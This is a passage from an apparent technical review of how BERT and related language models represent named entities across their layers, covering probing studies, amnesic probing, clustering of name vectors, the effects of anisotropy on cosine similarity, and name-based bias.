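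These answers differ because each layer adds to the vectors it receives and keeps most of their content. A late layer can therefore have the highest score while contributing almost nothing itself. Layer 9 of BERT-base scored highest for names, but it improved on layer 8 by only 0.26 points, and its 0.05-point lead over layer 10 might well disappear if someone trained the probes again. A safer conclusion is that the score for names is close to its maximum from layer 8 to layer 11.

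Papers that seem to disagree about where BERT represents entities may be reporting different quantities. This matters especially for the best-known claim about BERT's layers.

### The pipeline hypothesis

Older language software often worked as a pipeline. One program labelled the parts of speech, another used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones found the names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked expressions that referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that information for these tasks appears in roughly the same order in BERT's layers.

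Their probe for entities had an easier job than Liu and colleagues' probe. It received the exact span of words that made up a name and only had to choose its type. The labels came from OntoNotes, a dataset with more types than CoNLL-2003, including dates and a "geopolitical entity" label that covers countries, cities and states. Instead of testing one layer at a time, the researchers let the probe mix the layers:

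mixed vector = γ × sum over layers ℓ of (s(ℓ) × vector at layer ℓ)

The probe learns the weights s(ℓ), which sum to one, and the overall scale γ. The average layer number under these weights is the centre of gravity:

centre of gravity = sum over ℓ of (ℓ × s(ℓ))

A layer may get a large weight even if it repeats what lower layers already contain. For their other measure, Tenney and colleagues therefore trained a series of probes, starting with layer 0 alone and adding one layer at a time:

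gain(ℓ) = score using layers 0 to ℓ − score using layers 0 to ℓ − 1

expected layer = sum over ℓ of (ℓ × gain(ℓ)) / sum over ℓ of gain(ℓ)

Suppose a model has three layers above the embeddings, and the successive probes score 80, 90, 92 and 94. The gains are 10, 2 and 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 2) / 14, or about 1.4, even though the best score requires all three layers.

For BERT-large, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* gives these values:

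| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 3.39 | 11.68 |
| Entities | 4.64 | 13.16 |
| Coreference | 9.47 | 15.80 |

Both measures place entities between the other two tasks, but at very different depths. The expected layer is low because the probe could classify many names correctly once it had layer 1, and later layers brought smaller gains on harder cases. A similar average for Liu and colleagues' BERT-base scores, counting gains up to the peak, is about layer 2.7, whereas the best single layer is 9.

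If the probe weighted all 25 sets of vectors equally, the centre of gravity would be 12, so 11.68 and 13.16 are both close to what no preference would produce. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), which applied the method to Dutch and multilingual versions of BERT, notes that the probe learns these weights from its training data alone. They therefore don't show which layers matter for new text. The weights did change smoothly from layer to layer, which suggests that the models add and remove information gradually.

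Tenney and colleagues also followed individual sentences and found that the order didn't always hold. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "toronto" refers to a team, the probe's label for the word changed from a place to an organisation over layers 3 to 7. By layer 2 or 3, the probe for semantic roles had already identified Toronto as the one acted on. In a sentence beginning "china today blacked out a cnn interview", the entity label changed from a date to an organisation at layers 4 and 5. Ambiguous names can evidently take several layers to resolve, even if most names need only one or two.

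### What survives of the order

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) tested the claimed order statistically in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* Across Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks, the expected layer correlated strongly with that order (0.93), but the centre of gravity did not (0.32, p = 0.44).

Niu and colleagues also objected to the expected layer itself. They consider it a fallacy to average layer numbers, because the numbers only give the layers' order. The average is especially misleading when the gains are widely scattered. In a 24-layer model, a task that improved equally at every layer would have an expected layer of 12.5, even though its gains were not concentrated there. They found that the supposedly later tasks had more evenly spread gains, with a correlation of −0.87 between a task's place in the order and how far its gains departed from an even spread. Coreference may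 therefore have a high expected layer because it draws on the whole model, rather than because BERT handles it late.

As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the layers by their gain on each task and scored how closely this ranking matched depth. A score of 1 would mean that the gains shrank at every step up the model, so a "deep" task should score low. Parts of speech scored 0.66, coreference 0.43 and entities 0.38, which made entities look slightly deeper than coreference, the reverse of the pipeline. The scores for all eight tasks still followed the pipeline order fairly well (−0.79), but they followed the spread of the gains more closely. Niu and colleagues concluded that the evidence was equally consistent with different kinds of information running in parallel through all the layers.

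Their own probing method learned how much weight to give each layer and each word. They ran it with 20 random seeds on ten tasks, such as identifying a sentence's tense or detecting swapped words. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and between seeds, so a "best layer" found in a single experiment can be unreliable. Simple surface properties depended on lower layers, but grammatical and semantic tasks were almost impossible to tell apart by layer. None of the ten tasks involved entity labels, so the results don't measure how unstable the best layer is for names.

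The evidence for early gains holds despite the criticism. Niu and colleagues themselves pointed out that the largest gain in Tenney and colleagues' results came within the first four layers for all eight tasks, and at layer 1 for six of them. Liu and colleagues found the same for names, using a different dataset and a simpler probe.

There is also some evidence that parts of speech tend to come before names, and names before coreference. On Liu and colleagues' main part-of-speech dataset, BERT-base scores peaked at layer 6, compared with layer 9 for names and layer 11 for coreference. In BERT-large, scores for parts of speech peaked at layers 13 and 14 (a tie), names at layer 17 and coreference at layer 21. But some of these peaks are so flat that the exact layers mean little. For example, coreference scores in BERT-base varied by less than two points across all layers. On average, BERT probably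 resolves parts of speech somewhat earlier than entity types, but there is no good evidence that it finishes one before starting the other.

### How separable the entity types are

A probe tests one particular division of the words. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) used a broader measure, borrowed from neuroscience, called manifold capacity. A category's "manifold" is the cloud of vectors for all its occurrences. To calculate the capacity, one assigns each whole category at random to one of two sides, perhaps people and dates on one side and organisations and places on the other, and checks whether a flat boundary can separate them. With enough dimensions, almost any assignment works. The critical number of dimensions is the one at which half of the assignments work, and

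capacity = number of categories / critical number of dimensions

If 20 categories need 80 dimensions, the capacity is 0.25. A higher capacity means that the clouds are easier to separate. They may be smaller, vary in fewer directions or have less correlated centres.

The researchers sampled 50 occurrences of each OntoNotes entity tag and measured the capacity at each layer of the cased BERT-base. The capacity for entity tags rose with depth when they hid the word behind a mask symbol, but fell when they left the word visible.

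The rise is expected, because every masked position starts with the same token vector and can only gain information about the type of name from the sentence, layer by layer. A visible word starts with its own distinctive vector. As later layers mix in its surroundings, the vectors for each word's occurrences spread out, and different categories become harder to separate. The capacity for entity tags fell less than the capacity for individual words, so information from the sentence partly offset the spreading.

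Liu and colleagues also used visible words, but their probe scores rose for most of the model. The paper explains this apparent contradiction using parts of speech. A linear classifier trained on 80% of the data became more accurate at later layers, while one trained on only 10% became less accurate. Later layers thus seem to contain more information about the category, but in a form that takes more examples to learn. Plots of the vectors also showed different uses of the same word moving apart even as the categories became more mixed together overall.

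The paper also looked at ambiguous words, defined as those with at least three possible parts of speech. For these, the capacity rose even when the word was visible, most strongly in the middle layers. The experiment did not cover ambiguous names such as "Jordan" and "Chad", which can refer to a person or a country, but they might behave similarly.

### Does BERT use the information?

None of these measurements shows that entity types affect what BERT predicts, because the vectors could contain information that later calculations don't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the vectors and measuring how much worse its word predictions became.

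They began with an ordinary linear probe for the property. Such a probe relies on certain directions in the vector space, and one can remove a direction u, of length 1, from a vector h as follows:

new h = h − (h · u) × u

The new vector has no component along u, so the original probe can no longer use that direction. A new probe may still detect the property in other directions, so the researchers trained another, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to the part of BERT that predicts words.

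Any deletion might do some harm, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a further check, they attached the correct labels to the altered vectors and retrained the prediction step. If the deletion destroyed mostly entity information, restoring the labels should repair most of the damage.

For the OntoNotes entity labels, the procedure removed 133 of the 768 directions from the last-layer vectors of visible words, and 95 from those of masked words. The results for the uncased BERT-base, as the percentage of words predicted correctly, were:

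| Vectors | Word visible | Word masked |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94.00 | 57.71 |
| Random directions removed | 92.56 | 56.88 |
| Entity information removed | 83.14 | 48.39 |
| Entity information removed, correct labels attached | 96.06 | 60.35 |

The masked column is more informative because BERT's training consists mostly of recovering hidden words, whereas it only has to reproduce visible ones. In that column, removing entity information lowered the score by 9.3 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.8. Attaching the labels more than made up the loss, but this slightly overstates the recovery because, with visible words, retraining with the labels added 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been removed.

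This is good evidence that BERT's word predictions depend on entity information, or at least on something closely tied to it. The damage probably extended beyond names. About 86% of the words in the dataset are outside any name, so if the damage had been limited to names, predictions for about two-thirds of the words in names would have had to change from right to wrong. That is unlikely because hidden names are hard to guess exactly. Perhaps the model also began predicting names where only an ordinary word would fit. Elazar and colleagues saw a comparable effect after deleting part-of-speech information, when predictions such as "and" and "of" changed to "rotate" and "say".

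The removal test was necessary because a model may not use information that a probe can read. For example, a probe could identify the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. But deleting this information from the vectors of visible words slightly improved word prediction, from 94.00% to 94.21%. Across the six properties in the study, how well a probe could read a property had almost no correlation with how much removing it affected word prediction.

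The method removes only what a linear probe can find, including anything that happens to correlate with the labels. Elazar and colleagues caution against ranking properties by how much damage their removal does, because the number of deleted directions varies so much between properties. The experiment also removed all the entity labels together, including the basic distinction between names and other words, so it doesn't show how much BERT relies on the difference between a person and a country.

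Elazar and colleagues then deleted the information at one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. With masked words, removing entity information lowered accuracy most at layer 4. With visible words, it lowered accuracy most at layer 11, by 31 points, while deletions at some other layers raised accuracy slightly. Later layers can sometimes rebuild a deleted property from information that the linear probes missed, so a small loss doesn't prove that a layer's entity information is unimportant. Layers 4 and 11 both differ from layer 9, where Liu and colleagues' probes scored highest, but the two studies used different versions of BERT-base and different entity labels.

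## Which groups of names and places does BERT form on its own?

Clustering BERT's vectors without labels can show whether they separate German surnames from Arab ones, which probes trained on the four CoNLL-2003 labels can't. Dalvi and colleagues found that person names in BERT's last layer formed more than thirty small groups, many of them for people who shared an origin, a sport or a profession. Places also formed small groups, such as one for places in Germany.

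### From news text to labelled clusters

The researchers ran news sentences containing about five million words through the cased BERT-base. That was far too many to cluster, since Ward's method needs about 400 gigabytes of memory for just 200,000 vectors. They removed function words such as "the" and "of", words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 occurrences. They chose 1,000 clusters per layer to avoid both very large clusters, with over a thousand occurrences, and many tiny ones, with fewer than five different words.

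The annotators saw each cluster's words and the sentences they came from. They judged 87% of the 279 last-layer clusters in the sample meaningful, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They also judged whether each cluster would still make sense if combined with its sibling, the cluster that the algorithm would merge it with next. They said yes for 142 of the 187 clusters that had a sibling to examine. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands would combine into a cluster of rock bands.

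The 87% may be somewhat too high, because people are good at finding something in common in a list of words, and the study included no randomly assembled lists for comparison. The annotators also had instructions to look for shared meaning before grammar or spelling, which probably helps explain why 152 of their 174 different labels concern meaning.

### People and places in the last layer

These are some of the groups, with the number of different words in each:

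| People | Words | Places | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian surnames | 1,491 | Cities and counties in California | 297 |
| German surnames | 1,033 | Places in Canada | 236 |
| Arab names | 851 | Cities and states in Mexico | 123 |
| Actors | 589 | Places in Germany | 85 |
| Football players | 323 | Places in Belgium and the Netherlands | 83 |
| Names from *Game of Thrones* | 64 | Counties ending in "-shire" | 15 |

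The word counts come from an enlarged dataset, BERT ConceptNet, in which a classifier assigned words from another two million sentences to the labelled clusters. The classifier was correct on 75% of held-out examples, so Dalvi and colleagues kept only the assignments it made with at least 97% confidence, which gave them 997,195 labelled occurrences. They had first tried assigning each word to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked badly because the clusters were irregularly shaped.

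An ordinary named-entity tagger would label every name in the left half of the table "person". In the published list, about a third of the person groups have a label for origin or religion, and about a third have one for sport or entertainment. Many are groups of surnames, and a few are groups of first names.

Some groups reflect a word's position or capitalization as much as its meaning. Five of the person groups consist of names that begin sentences. Another contains city names in all capitals at the start of a sentence, which are probably the datelines that open news stories.

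Several other groups, including ones for Sweden, Brazil and Africa, have labels for "named entity" and an origin, but not for "person" or "location". They may contain both people and places, though the labels alone don't show whether they do. If they do, shared origin affected the grouping more than the difference between people and places, as in the invented example of Pierre and France.

The published list has labels for cities, counties and states but none for countries. The limit on word frequency may explain this, and some of the 721 unlabelled clusters could also be country clusters.

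### Why the names split

The number of clusters made some splitting inevitable. An average cluster has 210 occurrences, so if names made up a tenth of the data, they would fill about a hundred clusters of average size. Ward's method also penalizes large mergers. The penalty for merging two clusters of 10 occurrences is 5 times the squared distance between their averages, while for two clusters of 200 it is 100 times. Two large groups of surnames can therefore stay separate even when they are quite close together.

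The clustering algorithm had no information about nationality or football, yet many of its clusters grouped names by one or the other, so these were among the larger differences between the name vectors. Spelling may be part of the reason, since surnames from the same language often share endings. But it is unlikely to be the main explanation, because only 20 of the 1,000 clusters in the last layer matched a shared string of letters.

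Further merging may produce broader groups. *ConceptX* (2022), which describes a tool for exploring such clusters, gives the example of neighbouring clusters of Hindu and Muslim names that can be combined. The annotators of BERT's clusters considered only one merging step, so their work doesn't show whether the names would form a single group before merging with places.

### Trends across the layers

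The annotators labelled only the last layer, because the work was expensive. Nobody knows from this study whether the German surnames first came together at layer 1 or layer 11. To compare layers, Dalvi and colleagues counted the clusters that matched ready-made labels at the 90% threshold:

| Shared property | Clusters at layer 12 (of 1,000) | Trend with depth |
|---|---|---|
| String of letters | 20 | Highest at layer 0, then falls |
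| Suffix | 5 | Peaks in the lower-middle layers |
| Capitalisation | 229 | Lowest in the lower layers, then rises |
| Part of speech | 297 | Highest in the middle and upper layers |
| Semantic tag | 96 | Highest in the middle and upper layers |
| WordNet class | 39 | High at layer 0, falls after the middle |
| First word of a sentence | 35 | Appears mainly in the last layers |

Shared letters matter most in the lowest layers, because words with letters in common can share subword pieces. If the tokeniser splits two surnames into two pieces each, and both end in the piece "son", half of each surname's average at layer 0 comes from the same token vector. Later layers add information from the sentence, so the shared piece matters less.

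WordNet is a database that groups words by meaning. The lower-layer clusters that matched it or a similar word list included words for family relations and for directions in space. Such matches decline in the upper layers, but those layers don't necessarily lose this information. A word has the same WordNet labels in every sentence, whereas a tagger assigned parts of speech and semantic tags to each occurrence separately. The occurrences of a word move apart with depth, so labels that ignore the sentence should fit the clusters less well. The taggers were also built on BERT, which could have made their tags agree more with BERT's upper layers.

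The semantic tags are the study's closest thing to a layer-by-layer measurement of names, because one of them marks persons. But the published curve combines all 73 tags without showing persons separately. The rise in capitalisation may also reflect names clustering, since English capitalises them, although clusters of sentence-opening words would raise it too.

RoBERTa and XLNet, two other models of the same period, showed broadly similar trends, but in XLNet, matches with the grammatical and semantic labels dropped sharply in the last layers.

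### A clearer person category in ELMo

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, used a method halfway between probing and clustering. They trained a classifier to distinguish entities, such as names and dates, from other noun phrases, but never gave it the types of entity. The classifier had 32 internal classes, which it could use however it liked:

probability of an entity = σ(log of the sum over i = 1 to 32 of exp(wᵢ · h))

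Here h is the phrase's vector, wᵢ is a list of learned weights for class i, and σ converts any number into a probability. A high score for any one class is enough for the classifier to label the phrase an entity, and the class with the highest score becomes the phrase's group. The researchers added two terms to the training objective, one to encourage the use of many classes and the other to encourage a confident choice for each phrase. Without them, the classifier might have put every entity in the same class.

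They compared the resulting groups with the OntoNotes labels using a measure called B-cubed. For each person name, precision is the share of its group that are people, and recall is the share of all people who are in its group. F1 combines the averages of the two:

| Label | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Date | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.35 | 0.54 |

A low F1 score can mean that the model mixes people with other categories or that it splits them among several groups. If 100 people and 100 places share one group, precision for people is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. If the people are divided equally among four groups that contain nothing else, precision is 1, recall is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. Mixing accounts for at least part of BERT's low score. In the plots published by Michael and colleagues, BERT groups people with nationalities and with countries,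 cities and states, while ELMo has a distinct group for people.

This can be true even though Dalvi and colleagues found many clusters made up only of people. With 1,000 clusters, German surnames can have their own cluster even if German towns are close by. The classifier for BERT-large effectively used only seven or eight of its classes, so groups that were close could easily end up in the same class. Its training also rewarded features that separate entities from other phrases, and people and countries may share many of those features. Dalvi and colleagues also clustered single words from the last layer of BERT-base, while the classifier used whole phrases and a learned mixture of all of BERT-large's layers, so there are no classifier results for individual layers.

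Although the person group was weak, BERT-large does contain information about entity types. When the researchers gave the same kind of classifier the types during training, its overall B-cubed score was 0.87, compared with about 0.5 without them. Without the types, other divisions emerged more easily. Michael and colleagues also warned that their method can miss structure that is present.

They suggested that BERT's tokeniser might be partly responsible, because it splits rare words such as names into pieces, whereas ELMo builds a vector for each whole word from its letters. Some indirect evidence suggests that splitting matters. In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) inserted 686 American first names into multiple-choice questions about social situations and recorded which words in the wrong answers misled a fine-tuned BERT for each name. The patterns of error differed with the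 number of pieces, even among names of the same race and gender, and also differed by race when gender and the number of pieces were the same. But the study measured BERT's answers, so it doesn't show whether split names are harder to recognise as people.

Newer models still split names unevenly. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 tokenisers. Among fairly common American first names, 47% of those associated with white people were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 18% of those associated with Black people. They also found systematic differences in three models' internal representations between whole and split names matched for frequency, length and demographic group. They couldn't tell how much of this difference came from the splitting, because they didn't know how often each name had appeared in the training data.

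### Letting a language model label the clusters

People had labelled little more than a quarter of one layer. In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) used ChatGPT instead and released 39,000 labelled clusters from several models. Human evaluators checked ChatGPT's labels for 269 of the clusters that people had already labelled, and found 244 acceptable. They preferred ChatGPT's label in 82 cases and the human label in 58, and rated the two equally good in 121. With this many labels, researchers can train probes for much narrower categories than "person", such as male and female names.

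ChatGPT tended to assign a shared meaning to clusters that had none. For example, it described a cluster of third-person singular verbs as actions and events in news articles. Only about 1% of its labels concerned spelling or the form of words, compared with 17% of the human labels. Its standard prompt contained only a list of words, without their sentences, so it could recognise a list of Arab names but not judge whether anything in the text supported that grouping.

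Recent papers still use this approach. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that, for 500 clusters from models of computer code, machine labels were often more consistent than human ones. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) labels clusters from newer language models in a similar way, but treats the labels as hypotheses and doesn't use them to find or score the clusters. This precaution is sensible because a language model can produce a plausible label for almost any list.

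### Nineteen neurons or seventy-four

Dalvi and colleagues also used their dataset to find the smallest set of neurons in BERT that could identify a given category. A neuron here is one of the numbers in a word's vector. Identifying Muslim names took 19 neurons, while identifying persons in general took 74. The researchers concluded that some neurons specialise in very specific aspects of language, which might make it possible to remove a bias by adjusting only a few of them.

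The comparison is less striking than it seems. The 2,748 examples of Muslim names include only 106 different words, each appearing about 26 times on average. The same names almost certainly appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could have succeeded partly by memorising them. Most of the examples were also selected because another classifier, using BERT's vectors, had assigned them at least 97% confidence, so they are likely to be easy to identify with few neurons. The examples of persons came from a separate, hand-built dataset with no such filter.

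### Names grouped by origin

One sentence in the study was a list from a football report: "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". Nothing in it gives Musa's background, but BERT's vector for the name fell into a cluster associated with the Arab region. The player was probably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian who played for CSKA Moscow in 2018. If so, the cluster reflected a common association of the name but did not match the player's nationality.

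Word embeddings older than BERT also group names by origin or race. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) shows clusters of surnames from word2vec, including one with Mendez and Forero and another with Yu, Feng and Nakamura. *What's in a Name?* (2019) describes a similar experiment with names from a collection of biographies, in which six of the 12 clusters contained mostly white names and three contained mostly non-white ones. BERT's groups by origin may therefore already be present in its lowest layers and persist to the top, but nobody has labelled those layers to check.

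Dalvi and colleagues argued that grouping names in this way is natural but becomes a concern when a model uses it to make decisions. They gave the example of a loan assessment system, whose decisions should not depend on the background of the applicant's name. They didn't test whether the clusters affected any decision.

More recent work on larger models suggests that such internal associations can matter even when a model's answers look fair. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that gender, race and socioeconomic status affected how several models represented a user's expertise, including when the outputs did not differ between groups. Altering these representations directly changed the models' behaviour in a hiring task.

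However, the link between a name's group and a biased decision may be less direct than it looks. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing certain internal features reduced bias in predicting people's professions by 6–34%, but these features mostly responded to how formal the text was rather than to ethnic patterns in names. Race may also have a fairly small influence compared with a name's other properties. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models choosing between two names tended to prefer the one more associated with white people, but the order of the names had the largest effect, followed by gender, age and popularity, with race last.

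## How do a word's nearest neighbours change with depth?

In BERT's lowest layers, a word's nearest neighbours are mostly other forms and other occurrences of the same word. In higher layers, more of them share its meaning or its role in the sentence, although spelling still has a clear effect at layer 12. The change is hard to measure because just one of a vector's 768 numbers can largely determine the cosine similarities in the upper layers.

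### From spelling to meaning

*Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) gives an example, using the word "prepare" in a sentence about people getting hot air balloons ready. It compares the word's vector at three layers of BERT-base with the entries in the model's table of token vectors. These were the five closest entries:

| Layer | Closest entries, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | prepare, prepares, preparing, prepared, preparation |
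| 6 | start marker, prepare, mask symbol, prepared, prepares |
| 12 | start marker, mask symbol, end marker, preparation, readiness |

At layer 12, "prepare" itself ranked only tenth, behind "assemble" and "ignition", which may reflect the balloons. But the example compares vectors from higher layers with entries from layer 0. The markers at the top of the list suggest that the layer 12 vector had moved away from the entries for ordinary words, so its nearest neighbours among other vectors from that layer could be quite different.

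Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, measured the effect of spelling on a larger scale. They collected sentences containing target words such as "plane", which can mean an aircraft or a flat surface. For each target, they clustered its vectors from the cased BERT-base and compared the clusters with two other groupings. One grouped the sentences by the target's exact form, such as singular or plural, and the other by its meaning according to human judges. They scored each match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. The English results were:

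| Clusters compared with | Layer 1 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Word form | 0.907 | 0.389 |
| Meaning | 0.022 | 0.116 |
| Word form, after replacing each target with its dictionary form | 0.014 | 0.077 |
| Meaning, after the same replacement | 0.045 | 0.158 |

At layer 1, BERT's vectors for a word grouped almost entirely by its form, and at layer 12 they still matched form much better than meaning. Removing the differences in form improved the match with meaning, so spelling had obscured some information about meaning. English names have few inflected forms, so the effect may be smaller for them, but a cased model could still separate "France" from "FRANCE".

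*TopoAlign* (2026) describes a similar change in words with semantic labels. At layer 3, each group contained occurrences of a single word, largely regardless of label. By layer 12, occurrences of the same word with different labels had split into groups organised by label, though many labels still spanned several groups. The paper calls the final layer "task-aligned", so training on a particular task may have made the separation clearer than in the original BERT.

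### Why a cosine of 0.8 can mean little

Ethayarajh, in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector varies between sentences:

self-similarity of w = average cosine between w's vectors in two different sentences

A self-similarity of 1 means that the sentence doesn't affect the word's vector. In cased BERT-base, ELMo and GPT-2, self-similarity tended to fall with depth. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, even though they don't have many distinct senses. The variety of sentences a word appears in therefore seems to affect its self-similarity more than its number of meanings does. If so, the vectors for a country that appears in political news, football reports and recipes may vary more than those for a rare surname.

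But the raw values are misleading because a layer's vectors tend to point in similar directions. Ethayarajh measured this anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen words from different sentences. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. In BERT, it also generally rose with depth, but it fell sharply from layer 11 to layer 12.

Suppose that "Kenya" and "France" have a cosine of 0.5 at a lower layer, where random pairs average 0.1, and 0.8 at an upper layer, where random pairs average 0.7. The raw scores suggest that the two countries have become more similar. Ethayarajh instead subtracted the random average:

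lower layer: 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4

upper layer: 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1

By this measure, they have become much less similar. But a pair at the upper layer can exceed the random average by only 0.3, so subtraction alone exaggerates the decline. Another option is to subtract the layer's average vector first, as Schiekiera and colleagues did. If all the vectors have length 1 and extend equally far in the direction of the average, the new cosine is

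(raw cosine − random average) / (1 − random average)

This gives 0.44 at the lower layer and 0.33 at the upper one, a much smaller decline.

In this simple case, each correction adjusts every pair in a layer equally, so neither changes the order of a word's neighbours. This kind of anisotropy would therefore distort comparisons of cosine values between layers but would not affect neighbour purity or neighbour overlap. With real vectors, the adjustment can differ between pairs, so a word's nearest neighbours can change too.

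### One number among 768

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine into the contributions of individual dimensions (the separate numbers in a vector):

contribution of dimension i = (uᵢ × vᵢ) / (length of u × length of v)

These contributions add up to the cosine. If anisotropy were a property of the whole space, each of the 768 dimensions would contribute roughly 0.13% of the average cosine between random words. The researchers averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and found something very different:

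| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 10 | 0.40 | 82% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3% |

A dimension with a large but constant value would raise every cosine without affecting which pairs were most similar. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest dimension and tested how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. In BERT, the new cosines explained 99.9% of the variance in the old ones at layer 0, but only 4.6% at layer 11 and 21.3% at layer 12. A single dimension therefore largely determined which tokens were most similar in the last two layers.

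An invented example with three numbers per word shows how this can affect names. The first two numbers distinguish people from countries, and the third is an outlier dimension unrelated to either category:

| Word | Original vector | After standardisation |
|---|---|---|
| Maria | (1, 1, 10) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Ahmed | (1, 1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) |
| Kenya | (−1, −1, 10) | (−1, −1, 1) |
| France | (−1, −1, 2) | (−1, −1, −1) |

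With the original vectors, Maria's cosine is 0.96 with Kenya and 0.89 with Ahmed, so its nearest neighbour is a country. Subtracting the average vector, (0, 0, 6), doesn't help, because the third number still varies far more than the others. Maria's cosine becomes 0.78 with Kenya and −0.78 with Ahmed. Standardisation also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

new value = (old value − average for the dimension) / standard deviation of the dimension

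Maria's cosine is then 0.33 with Ahmed and −0.33 with Kenya, so the nearest neighbour is a person.

In the real models, the outlier dimensions responded especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. The random pairs included full stops, so these dimensions might have less effect on a comparison of only names and countries. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for ordinary straight-line distance, which Ward's clustering method uses. Even so, Dalvi and colleagues obtained mostly meaningful clusters from BERT's last layer, perhaps partly because they had removed very frequent tokens.

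The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity also don't necessarily have the most effect on a model's predictions. When the researchers set individual dimensions to zero, those that dominated cosine similarity in GPT-2 and XLNet had very little effect on word predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, so its outlier dimensions may carry more useful information.

### Do the upper layers really get worse?

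Earlier studies had suggested that BERT's upper layers represent word meaning less well. Ethayarajh reduced each word's contextual vectors to a single vector, their first principal component, and tested these vectors on standard benchmarks. SimLex-999 compares the similarity of word pairs with human ratings, while BLESS and AP test whether words group into the right categories. Higher scores are better:

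| BERT layer | SimLex-999 | BLESS | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.315 | 0.365 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.365 | 0.321 |
| 11 | 0.221 | 0.370 | 0.289 |
| 12 | 0.233 | 0.360 | 0.294 |

Agreement with the human ratings fell by about a quarter between layers 1 and 12, but the category scores fell much less, and hardly at all on BLESS. The changes between layers may therefore affect fine differences in similarity more than broad categories. These benchmarks test ordinary vocabulary, so the pattern could differ for names.

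Outlier dimensions may explain much of the apparent decline. Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections on 4,577 word pairs, using averaged contextual vectors:

- standardisation;
- subtracting the average vector alone;
- subtracting the average vector and then removing the seven directions in which the vectors vary most;
- replacing each vector's values with their ranks, so that an extreme value counts only as the highest or lowest.

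Standardisation worked best overall, improving agreement with human ratings everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Subtracting the average usually helped too. It did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the outlier dimensions varied too much there, as in the example of Maria. After correction, the later layers generally matched human ratings at least as well as the middle ones.

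So if neighbour purity, measured with raw cosines, falls near the top of BERT, that is weak evidence that the categories have become less distinct. Researchers should at least repeat the measurement with standardised vectors. This problem affects probes less because they can learn to ignore an unhelpful dimension.

### Losing and rebuilding the word

Real changes near the top of BERT are also likely if, as Liu and colleagues suggested, the last layers specialise in predicting words.

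Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, studied this using small models with six layers and 512 numbers per vector. They trained one to recover hidden words, as BERT does, another to predict the next word, and a third to translate. They then measured how much each layer's vectors revealed about the input word. To do this, they sorted the vectors for frequent words into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between words and clusters:

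information = sum over words w and clusters c of p(w, c) × log( p(w, c) / (p(w) × p(c)) )

The result is zero if a vector's cluster gives no information about the word, and highest if every cluster contains only one word. This information fell steadily with depth in the next-word model, while in the hidden-word model it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers.

A test with nearest neighbours gave almost the same curve. For each of 100 words, the researchers took 1,000 occurrences of the word and 9,000 occurrences of similar words that the model might confuse with it ("are", "was" and "were" for "is", for example). They calculated what share of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. For the hidden-word model, this share fell and then rose again near the top layers.

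The influence of adjacent words on a vector's nearest neighbours increased up to the second layer and then declined. In the higher layers, neighbours became less likely to share a detailed grammatical label. Voita and colleagues concluded that the model first gathers context, losing some information about the word itself, and later reconstructs that information.

The model reconstructs the word it predicts, which may differ from the word it received. When the researchers replaced words at random, as BERT's training does with some of the selected tokens, deeper layers held less information about the replacement and more about the original word.

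The early loss is probably only partial in BERT. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) reports that input tokens remain largely identifiable throughout BERT's layers when a mapping is trained from the later vectors back to the original ones and used to look up the nearest token. A word's identity can therefore have less effect on the raw distances between vectors and still be recoverable.

### What to expect for names in the last layers

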